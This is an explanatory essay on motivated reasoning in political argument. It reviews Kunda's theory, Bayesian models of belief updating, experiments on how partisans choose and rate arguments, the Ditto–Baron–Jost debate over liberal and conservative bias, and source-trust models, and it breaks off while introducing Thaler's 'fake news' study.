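# Motivated reasoning in political argument: how prior commitments shape the arguments people accept

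## What motivated reasoning is

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, judges or recalls evidence and arguments. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that a mind, once settled on an opinion, draws everything else in to support it. Psychologists have since looked for it in people's judgements of their health, their sports teams and themselves. Political scientists use it to explain why citizens with access to the same facts still disagree about them.

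A supporter and an opponent of a ban on carrying concealed handguns read the same study, which shows that crime fell in the cities with a ban. The supporter finds the result she hoped for and stops reading. The opponent keeps reading and notices that the researchers did not pick the cities at random and that crime was already falling in some of them. Those are fair criticisms, but if the figures had gone the other way, the supporter might well have been the one to notice these problems.

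Across three studies, McKenna and Dunning (2024) asked 2,799 people to interpret numerical data from research on gun control. In the first two studies, people reached the right conclusion more often when it suited their politics. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, and colleagues (2017) found that people's answers about a single set of figures split along political lines, and became less accurate, when the figures were labeled as coming from a gun control study.

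### Kunda's account

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the theory that most later work starts from. In the 1970s, critics had argued that every supposed case of wishful thinking could be explained without motivation, because people drew flattering conclusions when those conclusions fitted what they already believed. Kunda responded by describing how a wish could influence reasoning through ordinary mental operations. On her account, it affects which memories people recall, which rules of inference they apply and what new beliefs they form from them.

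She distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion. Accuracy goals generally make people think harder. In several experiments, people who expected to have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Warning people that they would have to do this worked only if they were told before they saw the information, which suggests that the warning changed how they took the information in. But people who want to be accurate can still be wrong, because they also need to know a better method than their usual one and recognise it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did.

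Kunda argued that a directional goal leads people to the beliefs and rules most likely to yield the conclusion they want. They still cannot believe whatever they like, because they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the desired conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. They maintain an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from two other psychologists. It is an illusion because they do not notice that they have searched only part of what they know, and that they might have made an equally respectable case for the opposite view if they had wanted to.

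An experiment by Kunda and William Klein shows that people's wishes influence their judgments, but only within limits set by the evidence. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and first saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him as a partner rated his knowledge of history more highly. Those who expected him as an opponent still rated him above average, since a perfect score was hard to ignore, but they thought luck mattered more in the game and the average student was better at it than the other group did. The experimenters assigned these roles at random, so the two groups had no reason to start with different beliefs about him.

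Kunda interpreted a study of capital punishment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) in the same way. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty judged a study's methods more harshly when it contradicted their view. Yet right after reading a single study, before the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms, participants on both sides had moved towards its conclusion, even if it contradicted their view. They rejected unwelcome evidence only once they had an answer to it.

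It is less certain how much the wish itself biases reasoning. Kunda conceded that most of the evidence for a biased search of memory was indirect, and she suggested that motivation might play a much smaller role, only leading people to ask a loaded question, such as "Does the ban work?" instead of "Does the ban fail?" People testing any idea tend to look for instances that fit it, whether or not they want it to be true. In one experiment, participants asked whether they were extraverted remembered more extraverted things about themselves than participants asked whether they were introverted. If this is the whole mechanism, motivation affects only which question people ask, and the bias in their answers comes from the ordinary tendency to look for confirming instances.

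A person can have both goals at once. Someone may badly want the truth about handguns and also badly want the ban to work, so Hutmacher and colleagues treat the two wishes as separate quantities. Kunda suspected that a strong accuracy goal might sometimes increase bias, because people would put the extra effort into better justifications. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. The term "motivated reasoning" usually refers to cases where a directional goal is strong enough to prevail over the wish to be accurate, though some writers conclude that all reasoning is motivated because it always involves goals.

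### Neighbouring terms

Several other terms turn up in the same discussions, and writers often swap them for one another.

Confirmation bias is the loosest of these terms. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, uses it for crediting information according to how well it fits what one already believes. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reserve it for seeking out information that fits. They use two other terms for how people respond to information once they have it. The prior attitude effect is the tendency to rate arguments that support one's existing position as stronger than those that oppose it, and disconfirmation bias is the tendency to spend more effort finding fault with the opposing arguments. Druckman and McGrath count all three as signs of a directional goal, but confirmation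 bias as Kahan defines it doesn't require wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Someone who would be delighted to learn that handgun bans save lives may still distrust a study that finds they do, because everything else she has read suggests otherwise.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, define partisan bias as evaluating otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports one's political beliefs or allegiances than when it challenges them. This definition does not specify a cause. An experimenter can find partisan bias by comparing how people evaluate two versions of a study that differ only in the result, but this comparison alone does not establish whether people wanted one result or merely expected it.

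Identity-protective cognition, by contrast, is defined as motivated reasoning with a particular cause, the goal of keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. The opponent of the handgun ban might have no feelings about handguns and still find fault with the study if agreeing with it would set him apart from his friends.

Belief perseverance is continuing to hold a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Suppose the supporter learns that the author of the study invented the figures, but still believes in the ban about as firmly as she did after reading the study. Her wish to believe in the ban could explain this, but so could reasons she thought of in the meantime for why a ban should work, which do not depend on the figures.

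### Where a wish would enter

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to say where in the reasoning a wish would do its damage. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express a person's prior belief, or how probable she thinks a claim is before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that a ban works. If a study would get its result 60 per cent of the time when the ban works and 20 per cent of the time when it does not, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

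Before reading that study, a believer puts the probability that the ban reduces crime at 0.8, and a sceptic puts it at 0.2. After reading it, both judge that the ratio is 3.

| Reader | Prior probability | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0.80 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The believer is now nearly sure that the ban works, while the sceptic still thinks it probably does nothing. But both became more confident that it works, the sceptic by a larger amount, and neither reasoned badly. A second, independent study of the same strength would raise their probabilities to 0.97 and 0.69, so both would then think the ban probably works. Continued disagreement after seeing the same evidence is therefore weak grounds for accusing anyone of bias.

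The gap between two groups' beliefs can widen even without motivated reasoning. Kahan imagines an experiment on climate change with three Democrats and three Republicans, who all agree that a study has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of human causes. Before the experiment, two Democrats and one Republican think humans are probably responsible. Afterwards all three Democrats do, because the study raises the doubtful one's estimate from 33 to 60 per cent, but still only one Republican does. One doubtful Republican's estimate rises only from 1 to 3 per cent. The other two Republicans have already taken the study into account, so they are right not to count it again.

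The motivated reader's mistake is to set the ratio according to which side a study supports. Suppose the believer and the sceptic read two studies of the handgun ban with equally good methods and opposite results, one with a ratio of 3 and the other with a ratio of one third. For an even-handed reader, the two cancel out and her view doesn't change. But if each reader accepts the welcome study at full strength and finds enough fault with the unwelcome one to treat it as worthless, with a ratio of 1, the believer rises from 0.8 to 0.92 and the sceptic falls from 0.2 to 0.08. The same balanced evidence has left them further apart, a pattern psychologists call attitude polarization. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and each could probably defend every criticism of the study he or she rejected.

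Bayes' rule does not forbid people from using their prior beliefs to decide how much weight new evidence deserves. Kahan notes that the rule covers how to use a likelihood ratio but not how to arrive at one. He adds the condition that the ratio must come from criteria that serve the truth and do not depend on what the reader already believes. In his terms, a reader who takes the ratio from her prior belief shows confirmation bias, and one who takes it from her political group's position shows politically motivated reasoning. Not everyone accepts the condition, since there is a case for looking harder at a result that conflicts with a great deal of earlier evidence. It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone meets it because, as Druckman and McGrath point out, people who want only the truth can differ in whom they trust. A sceptic who gives a criminology study of guns a ratio of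 1, and so leaves his belief unchanged, may be protecting his view of guns, or he may distrust criminologists whatever they find.

### Size, cause and values

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments that used matched information, with more than 18,000 American participants in total, and found an average partisan bias of r = .245, with almost no difference between liberals and conservatives. Here r is a correlation, and 0 would mean no bias. The effect is real but fairly modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Most of the experiments tested judgements of scientific studies, policies and politicians' conduct. Ditto and colleagues left out experiments with persuasive essays whose content differed between the two sides, so their average is only an indirect guide to how people treat the arguments they meet in political life.

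The cause is harder to pin down, because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, gives the example of a friend who keeps attributing a saying to Mark Twain after seeing good evidence that Twain never said it. The friend may doubt the source of the evidence, or he may not want to admit that he has misinformed people for years, and he would behave the same way in either case. The convenience of a belief does not show which explanation is right. Kahan warned in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that without an independent account of the mechanism, the explanation is circular, because a belief's usefulness serves both as the cause of the belief and as the evidence for that cause.

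Whether a handgun ban reduces crime is a factual question that evidence can help answer. Most political arguments also contain a value claim, about what the state may do to people or what one group owes another, and there is some reason to expect more bias where such claims are at stake. In a survey experiment with American adults, *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) found that people favoured expert evidence on their own side most strongly when they held their attitude as a matter of moral conviction. This finding still concerns how people treat evidence. If someone says that a ban would be unjust even if it saved lives, no crime figure could make her claim more probable, so judging whether her critics have treated her argument fairly requires another benchmark.

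## How people choose and judge political arguments

There is no formula for how strong an argument about gun rights or affirmative action is, so experimenters give the same arguments to people on both sides and compare how the two groups treat them. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, political scientists at Stony Brook University in New York, used this method in two experiments with students, 126 in the first and 136 in the second. They followed the students from choosing which arguments to read through to their final opinions.

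Each student did two tasks. In one, the student chose which arguments to read about either gun control or affirmative action. In the other, the student read and judged four arguments on each side of the remaining issue. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from interest groups, told the students to be even-handed, and measured their attitudes before and after each task. They also tested how much each student knew about politics, which they call political sophistication.

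### Which arguments people open

In the choosing task, students could open eight of sixteen arguments on a computer screen. Before opening an argument, they saw only the name of the organisation that made it. For gun control, the organisations were the two main American parties, the National Rifle Association and a group campaigning against handguns, and the students knew where each stood. Although they were supposed to learn enough to explain the issue to other students, the politically sophisticated students chose like-minded sources 70 to 75 per cent of the time, or for about six of their eight arguments.

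The students chose arguments by the name of the source, before reading the arguments themselves. Someone who thinks the National Rifle Association is dishonest has a reason to skip what it says, even if she would like to hear the best case for gun rights. The students also opened about two arguments from the other side, so they did not avoid it completely.

In 2009, William Hart and colleagues pooled the experiments on this kind of choice, including many unrelated to politics. They found a moderate preference, of 0.36 of a standard deviation, for information that supported what people already thought over information that opposed it. The preference was larger when people held their view with conviction or connected it with their values. But people preferred opposing information when it would help them with something they were trying to do. That makes the behaviour of the Stony Brook students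 more striking, because anyone who has to explain a dispute to others needs to know both sides of it.

Selective exposure can make beliefs one-sided even if people judge everything they read fairly. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a handgun ban works, and that each argument she might read has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of its own side. Reading four arguments from each side would leave her at 60 per cent, but reading six arguments that the ban works and two that it doesn't would take her to 88 per cent. Her only mistake would be failing to allow for how she chose the arguments.

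### How strong they find them

The classic evidence that people rate arguments as stronger when they agree with the conclusion comes from a 1979 experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with strong and consistent views, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding the opposite. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which result. For each study, the students saw the result first, then read about its methods and what critics had said, and rated the study on a scale from -8 to 8.

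Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people, using data they had collected in 2014. The ratings of how convincing each study was show the same pattern in both experiments:

| Group | Study finding deterrence | Study finding the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | -1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | -2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | -0.1 |
| Opponents, 2014 | -1.5 | 0.7 |

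In a 1979 experiment, opponents of the death penalty rated a study that supported their view almost exactly in the middle of the scale. The gap between their ratings of the two studies came from how poorly they rated the one that contradicted their view.

The experiment is better known for the changes of view that the students reported after reading both studies. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Lord and colleagues concluded that mixed evidence had driven the two sides apart. But they had asked the students how much their views had changed, rather than comparing measurements taken before and after. A student who has just written an essay on why one study is sound and the other is flawed may well say that he has moved towards the sound study's conclusion, even if he hasn't.

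Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found heavily lopsided ratings, along with polarization in the changes people reported in their views. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured views directly before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that polarization is real but infrequent. The lopsided ratings are therefore much better established than the polarization that made the experiment famous.

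Rating a study's methods takes some skill, and the students in 1979 judged only one issue. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, used seven issues and arguments that almost anyone could assess, each with one premise and one conclusion. For example, one argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people may be sentenced to death, and an opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed person will never commit another crime.

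In their first experiment, Edwards and Smith asked 54 University of Michigan students to judge arguments on seven issues, four to six weeks after the students had stated their beliefs. They told the students to judge only how far each conclusion followed from its premise, not whether they agreed with it. Students with fairly strong beliefs still rated arguments against their position about half as strong as arguments for it on five of the issues: the death penalty, hitting children, hiring minorities, parental consent for abortion, and adoption by gay and lesbian couples. Their ratings did not differ significantly on executing murderers under 16 or on random alcohol checks for drivers. The students had reported knowing relatively little about those two issues, and Edwards and Smith suspected that they had less reason to argue over them.

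The instructions make the result harder to dismiss. A person who supports the death penalty has reason to doubt the conclusion that it should be abolished, but that does not affect how well the conclusion follows from the premise. The students may have ignored this distinction, or found it too fine to apply, and reported how persuaded they were. Even then, they would have failed to judge the argument separately from the position it supports.

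Taber and Lodge found the same effect with longer arguments taken from real political debate. Students told to be even-handed still generally rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. Supporters and opponents read the same eight arguments and disagreed about which ones were good. A difference in quality between the two sides' arguments cannot explain that disagreement, though one side's may really have been better, since nobody had matched their content.

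### What they do while reading

People could rate their own side's arguments higher because they are generous to those arguments, hard on the other side's, or both. How long they spend reading each argument and what thoughts they list about it give some idea of which explanation is right.

Edwards and Smith proposed that reading an argument automatically brings to mind what people already believe about the issue. If the argument fits those beliefs, they accept it more or less as it stands. If it doesn't, they deliberately search their memory for material that would undermine it, and whatever they find lowers their rating. People should therefore take longer over arguments they disagree with and recall more material in response, which other explanations do not predict. One rival explanation is that people have more arguments for their own side stored in memory. They would then recall mostly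 friendly material whichever argument they read, but no more of it when they disagreed with the argument. Edwards and Smith thought Kunda's account had the same implication, because in her view people search memory for support for the conclusion they want whether or not they agree with the argument.

The results mostly supported the deliberate search. Students spent longer on uncongenial arguments for all seven issues, and significantly longer for the five that showed a bias in the ratings. They spent about 12 seconds on each argument on average. They then had three minutes to write down whatever came to mind about one conclusion from each issue. They wrote more when they disagreed with the conclusion, though the difference was clearly significant on only three issues. On the five issues with a bias in the ratings, they wrote significantly more refutations of conclusions they opposed than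 of conclusions they shared. They also tended to repeat themselves when arguing against something. One student, defending adoption by gay couples, wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and money.

One weakness is that the students wrote down their thoughts after rating the arguments. Their objections may have lowered the ratings, or the students may have thought of them only when Edwards and Smith asked.

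A second experiment examined the role of feeling. People who care more about an issue usually say they know more about it, so Edwards and Smith selected 85 Brown University students who scored near the average on a test of facts about the death penalty. They all read the argument about executing innocent people. Supporters of the death penalty rated it weaker than opponents did, and supporters with strong feelings rated it lowest. The evidence that feeling widened the gap between the two sides was only marginal statistically.

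Taber and Lodge also timed their students and asked them to list their thoughts. Those who had strong attitudes or knew a lot about politics spent roughly four to seven seconds longer on arguments that opposed their views. They used the time to argue against them, whereas they tended to accept arguments that supported their views without much criticism. This disconfirmation bias differs from the popular picture of people who refuse to listen, because these students gave the other side's arguments more attention than their own.

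Scrutiny of opposing arguments may also explain why the evidence for biased memory is weak. Alice Eagly and colleagues pooled the experiments on this in 1999 and found that people remembered information that agreed with their views only slightly better than information that didn't. This advantage varied greatly between experiments and had shrunk over the years. People should forget claims they ignore, but arguing with a claim is a good way to remember it, so a person who looks hard for the flaws in an opponent's argument may recall it as well as a supporter does. *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment* (Celniker and colleagues, 2024) still lists remembering among the things partisans do selectively, together with seeking out and believing, although it is the least secure of the three on the pooled results.

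### Who showed no bias

Taber and Lodge compared the third of students who knew most about politics with the third who knew least, and the third with the strongest attitudes with the third with the weakest. The students who knew least and those with the weakest attitudes were mostly unbiased, although they showed some bias about gun control in the first experiment. The students who became more extreme by the end were mainly those with the most knowledge or the strongest views. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes at the start and end, which the 1979 study had not done.

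Only half the students did a given task on a given issue, so the subgroups in these comparisons had just 17 to 24 members. In a group of 20, a simple correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant, far larger than the typical effect in this field. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest bias among the less knowledgeable students. It is safer to conclude that these students had a smaller bias than the others, rather than none.

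Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009), in *The Motivated Processing of Political Arguments*, extended the work to eight local and national issues and varied the form of the arguments. They again found that people discounted arguments they disagreed with. How strongly people did so depended on their knowledge and the strength of their attitudes, but not on the form of the argument. The researchers also found polarization, so the result was not peculiar to guns or affirmative action.

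The political scientist James Druckman did not dispute the internal logic of the 2006 experiments, but he argued in 2012 that they might substantially overstate how much motivated reasoning occurs in political life. His concern is reasonable because the students answered questions about their attitudes just before each task, which brought those attitudes to mind, and they lost nothing by judging an argument badly. The effects were also clearest among students who knew or cared a lot about the issue. Many citizens have no firm opinion on most issues, and Taber and Lodge's evidence suggests that they would judge arguments more evenly.

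Experiments may also understate the bias in one respect, because participants were told to be even-handed, and hardly anyone reading about politics at home has just been told that. But this matters most for people who already have strong views. For them, the experiments may measure the bias accurately or even underestimate it, but generalizing from the experiments to the whole public would make people seem more biased than they are.

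### How large the bias is

Ditto and colleagues found an average bias of r = .245 across 51 experiments. Suppose one person rates a congenial version of a study or policy and another rates an uncongenial version. With no bias, the first person would give the higher rating half the time. With a correlation of .245, she would do so about 64 per cent of the time, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve and equal numbers of people rate each version. A bias of this size is easy to detect in a large group but would often go unnoticed in a single conversation.

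| Estimate | Experiments | r | How often the congenial version gets the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51 | .245 | 64% |
| Liberals | 51 | .235 | 63% |
| Conservatives | 51 | .255 | 65% |
| Everyone, published experiments | 42 | .266 | 65% |
| Everyone, unpublished experiments | 9 | .139 | 58% |

The difference between published and unpublished work suggests that the average may be somewhat too high, since clear effects are easier to publish than weak ones. But the comparison includes only nine unpublished experiments, and other checks for this problem found no sign of it.

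The effects also varied widely between experiments, from .001 to .696, and Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie anywhere from almost nothing to .486. They could not explain this variation. The size of the effect did not depend significantly on whether the experimenters varied the content of the information or its source, whether the information was scientific, or which political topic it concerned. The 1979 capital punishment experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of the bias, because it produced the second largest effect, .643, and tested only 48 people, who were selected for their strong views.

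### Liberals and conservatives

Ditto and colleagues also asked 951 American visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats thought Republicans were much more biased, and Republicans thought the same of Democrats. Many psychological studies have linked conservatism to rigid thinking and resistance to unwelcome information, which would suggest more bias on the right.

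Ditto and colleagues compared liberals and conservatives within each experiment and found no clear difference in bias on average. The pooled difference was .009, with a margin of uncertainty from -.020 to .038. Single experiments often showed a difference, but the more biased group varied. In one experiment on health care, conservatives had a bias of .449 and liberals had a bias of .106. In another, on several social policies, liberals had a bias of .536 and conservatives had a bias of -.201.

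The negative number means that the conservatives, too, preferred the version that suited liberals. This shows how much the comparison depends on the materials. If one version appeals more to everybody, the side it favours will look more biased and the other less, even if their politics affect them equally. Averaging over many experiments removes this problem only if the materials do not lean the same way overall.

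In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) first objected that researchers had picked the issues for other purposes and had tended to avoid those on which one side would be more biased than the other. The 51 experiments were therefore not a representative sample of political disagreements, and equal average bias across them would not show that liberals and conservatives are equally biased in general.

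In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues argued that most of the researchers had little reason to make the two sides come out equal, since they had not set out to compare them and did not even report separate results. Psychologists are mostly liberal, and might just as easily have chosen issues that made conservatives look bad. The experiments also covered many of the most contentious issues in American politics, including abortion, guns, immigration, health care and global warming. Ditto and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all political issues in order to sample them properly.

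That is a good answer to the suggestion that researchers rigged the comparison, but it doesn't address the point about sampling. Researchers can't conclude that liberals and conservatives are equally biased across all of politics if nobody can say what a representative set of issues would be. They found that liberals and conservatives in the United States were about equally biased when judging information they were given on the issues researchers chose. Ditto and colleagues accept a good part of this, writing that their results do not settle the matter and that the two sides could still differ in what they seek out or remember.

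The second objection applies to the whole body of research. Baron and Jost argued that it is rational to judge new information by what one already believes, so the experiments might not have measured bias at all. Ditto and colleagues replied that they had left out experiments that only measured people's general opinions after reading something, since prior beliefs ought to affect those opinions. They had kept experiments in which people judged nearly identical versions of the information itself. They conceded that someone faced with an unfamiliar policy may reasonably rely on a party they trust.

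They also pointed to cases where people's prior beliefs do not seem to justify their judgments. People were more willing to accept an ambiguous mark on a ballot paper as a vote if it was for their own candidate. People also judged the same dirty campaign trick to be worse when the other party used it. They may well believe that their opponents play more dirty tricks, but this does not make a given trick any worse. People were also more likely to see intimidation in a video of a protest when they opposed the cause.

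These examples are persuasive, but the size of the bias varied. In the meta-analysis it was .366 for the protest video, .194 for the campaign tricks and only .041 for the ballots, which was not statistically significant. The ballot experiment involved just 100 students. Of the three, it is perhaps the one where prior beliefs would least justify a difference, and there was hardly any.

Ditto and colleagues also surveyed 401 Americans, and more than 90 per cent agreed that results of these kinds showed bias, with no difference between left and right. The survey shows how people use the word "bias", which makes the results relevant to political accusations of bias. It does not show whether the judgements were irrational, or whether they came from a wish rather than a prior belief.

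Baron and Jost's third objection was about bias among psychologists. Ditto and colleagues had suggested that a mostly liberal profession might overlook bias among liberals. Baron and Jost answered that psychologists faced stronger pressure to treat the two sides as equivalent when they are not. Ditto and colleagues agreed that false equivalence would be just as bad for research, but thought there was better evidence of a liberal slant. They cited a survey in which most social psychologists said they would discriminate against conservatives, at least somewhat, when hiring or reviewing papers.

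They also saw in the criticism a claim that liberals must be less biased because more of their beliefs are true. Even if liberals' beliefs are more accurate, that would not show that they reason more fairly. Two people can be equally biased in how they treat arguments, and one can still have more accurate beliefs because she happens to trust a more reliable newspaper.

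## Telling desire apart from prior belief

Most people who want a handgun ban to work also believe that it does. When they rate a study that favours the ban above one that doesn't, either the desire or the belief may be the reason. Comparing them with opponents of the ban doesn't show which, because opponents differ from them in both. Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem, because two different mental processes lead to the same behaviour.

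They point out that telling desire apart from prior belief matters to anyone trying to persuade. Someone who rejects climate science because she distrusts scientists might listen to a person she trusts more. If she rejects it because she doesn't want it to be true, a more credible messenger may not help, and the persuader would have to change what she has at stake.

### What someone with no wishes would do

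Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, imagine a manager who has doubts about an employee. She reviews his work, asks twelve of his colleagues about him and concludes that he is doing a bad job. Then another colleague tells her that he is very capable. She has no particular reason to think this colleague less reliable than the others, but she can sensibly conclude that the colleague is a poor judge of work or happened to see the employee on a good day. People dismiss unwelcome studies for the same two reasons, that the method was poor or the result was a fluke, and the manager can reason this way without wanting the employee to fail.

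Gerber and Green put this into a formula. Suppose a voter has an estimate of how corrupt a politician is, and a report gives a different figure. If bell curves describe both uncertainties, her new estimate should be

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

where V₀ is the variance of her old estimate, which measures how unsure she is of it, and V₁ is the variance of the report. Say she puts the politician at 2 on a ten-point scale, the report puts him at 8, and the report has four times the variance of her own estimate. She should move a fifth of the way, to 3.2. She will still think the report is much too high, and will say so if asked, but she has moved towards it.

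A low opinion of unwelcome evidence is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule, but shifting one's beliefs in the opposite direction from the evidence usually isn't. Gerber and Green allow two exceptions. First, people may care about different things. If one report shows that executions deter murder and another shows that the state sometimes executes innocent people, two voters can accept both reports and still move apart on the death penalty. Second, people may disagree about which part of a mixed body of evidence is more precise. Gerber and Green doubted that the second exception could explain polarization in the laboratory, because differences in weighting should average out unless there is some bias.

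They then looked at how approval of American presidents changed from year to year between 1953 and 1988. Changes among Democrats and changes among Republicans had a correlation of 0.77. When approval rose or fell among independents, it moved by about as much among partisans, whether the news was good or bad for their side. If people had filtered out bad news about their own party, a president's supporters would have kept approving of him while everyone else turned against him. With only 29 yearly changes, however, the analysis could have missed partisans discounting bad news by a third. The parallel movement also doesn't explain the large, persistent gap in approval between the parties.

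In *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, Onishi (2026) found something similar in Britain. During a national survey, a video unexpectedly came out about Partygate, the scandal over gatherings at the prime minister's office during Covid lockdowns. Ratings of the government fell even among the governing party's supporters. Onishi argues that partisans have little scope for motivated reasoning when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. The finding fits Kunda's view that people need some support for the conclusion they want, but it doesn't show what they do with weaker evidence.

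A more direct approach is to compare people who share a belief but want different things. In 1987 Kunda chose women who drank coffee and women who didn't, with roughly equal opinions about whether coffee was bad for them. The coffee drinkers were less convinced by evidence that it was. When Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken used the same materials in 1992, both groups moved towards the evidence of harm, but the non-drinkers moved further. Non-drinkers who read evidence against the harm also became more convinced of it, which neither a wish nor Bayes' rule readily explains. Groups with matching opinions may also differ in how sure they are, and by the formula above, a coffee drinker who was more certain of the same estimate should have moved less, whatever she wanted. Two such groups would be harder to find in politics, where people who want different things rarely believe the same thing.

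### Why random assignment is not enough

Experimenters usually control for differences between people by randomly assigning them to conditions. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that random assignment often fails to do this in the two standard designs. In one, which they call outcome switching, everyone reads about the same methods, but the experimenter varies whether the result suits the reader's politics. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but the experimenter varies which party endorses it.

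Random assignment can show that changing the result or the endorsement changed people's judgements. Attributing this effect to political motivation also requires assuming that the change affected judgements only through motivation, which statisticians call excludability. This assumption is doubtful in both designs. Changing the result alters how well it suits a reader's politics, but also how well it fits her other beliefs. A party's endorsement may stir her loyalty, but it also gives her information about a policy she may know little about.

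This objection applies to the experiments that Ditto and colleagues pooled. The average effect across those experiments is still a fair estimate of partisan bias, but not of how much people's wishes distort their judgements.

Druckman and McGrath reached a similar conclusion about research on climate change. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus made most groups more likely to accept that humans cause climate change, but it had no such effect on Republicans who knew a lot about politics. They may have been protecting their view, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists to begin with. Druckman and McGrath conclude that researchers have little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

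### How the same report can divide people

Someone who wants only the truth should trust a source less after it makes a claim she thinks improbable. People's tendency to distrust sources that disagree with them is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks.

Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one flips a coin. The source reports that a policy works. Before the report, a sceptic put the probability that the policy works at 0.1, and a believer put it at 0.9.

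The sceptic thinks a reliable source had a 0.1 chance of giving this report and an unreliable one had a 0.5 chance. The likelihood ratio for reliability is 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, which lowers her odds that the source is reliable from even to 1 to 5, a probability of 0.17. For the believer, the ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability to 0.64.

Both listeners should still become more confident that the policy works. If it works, a source of unknown reliability would say so with probability 0.75, because half the time the source is reliable and certain to say so, and the other half it has an even chance of saying so. If the policy doesn't work, the probability that the source says it does is 0.25. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 for both.

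| Judgement | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy works, before the report | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Source is reliable, before the report | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Source is reliable, after the report | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Policy works, after the report | 0.25 | 0.96 |

If an experimenter asked these two people only about the source, they would look like a typical case of partisan bias, even though neither has a preference about the policy and both have followed Bayes' rule exactly.

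The difference in trust also carries over to other subjects. Suppose the same source makes a claim about an unrelated question, and both listeners assign the claim a probability of 0.5 before hearing it. The sceptic should rise to 0.58 and the believer to 0.82. They now disagree about this question only because they held different views on the first one. After years of this, two people who both wanted only to be right could trust quite different newspapers.

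Political sources are often biased rather than simply unreliable. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, give the example of a politician who has repeatedly defended her party's disastrous policies. When the party finally passes a successful one, she will obviously praise it, but listeners who tracked only how often she was right would expect her to call it a failure. In the model, an impartial expert reports the truth, an impartial non-expert guesses, and a fully biased source backs whatever suits its side. A claim that suits the speaker's side therefore carries less information than one that embarrasses it.

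The model predicted people's judgements well in two studies, but the participants were working out what a character in a fictional country should believe and had no stake in the answer. The results show that people can make these inferences, though they may make them less well about their own party.

Even moving away from a claim can be reasonable. If a listener thinks a politician understands a policy well and wants the opposite of what she wants, his support for it is a reason for her to oppose it. In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion*, Bullock (2009) used formal models of learning to show that people who follow Bayes' rule need not come to agree as they learn more. He concluded that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias. On his account, most partisans do not follow the rule, but their responses to new information are surprisingly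 similar to those of people who do.

### A message that should change nothing

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided the problem by using messages that would teach someone following Bayes' rule nothing about the source. Participants first answered factual questions with numbers. In one, they estimated the rate of murder and manslaughter in the United States in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, after being told that it had been 54 per million in 2008. They had to give their median, the figure they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

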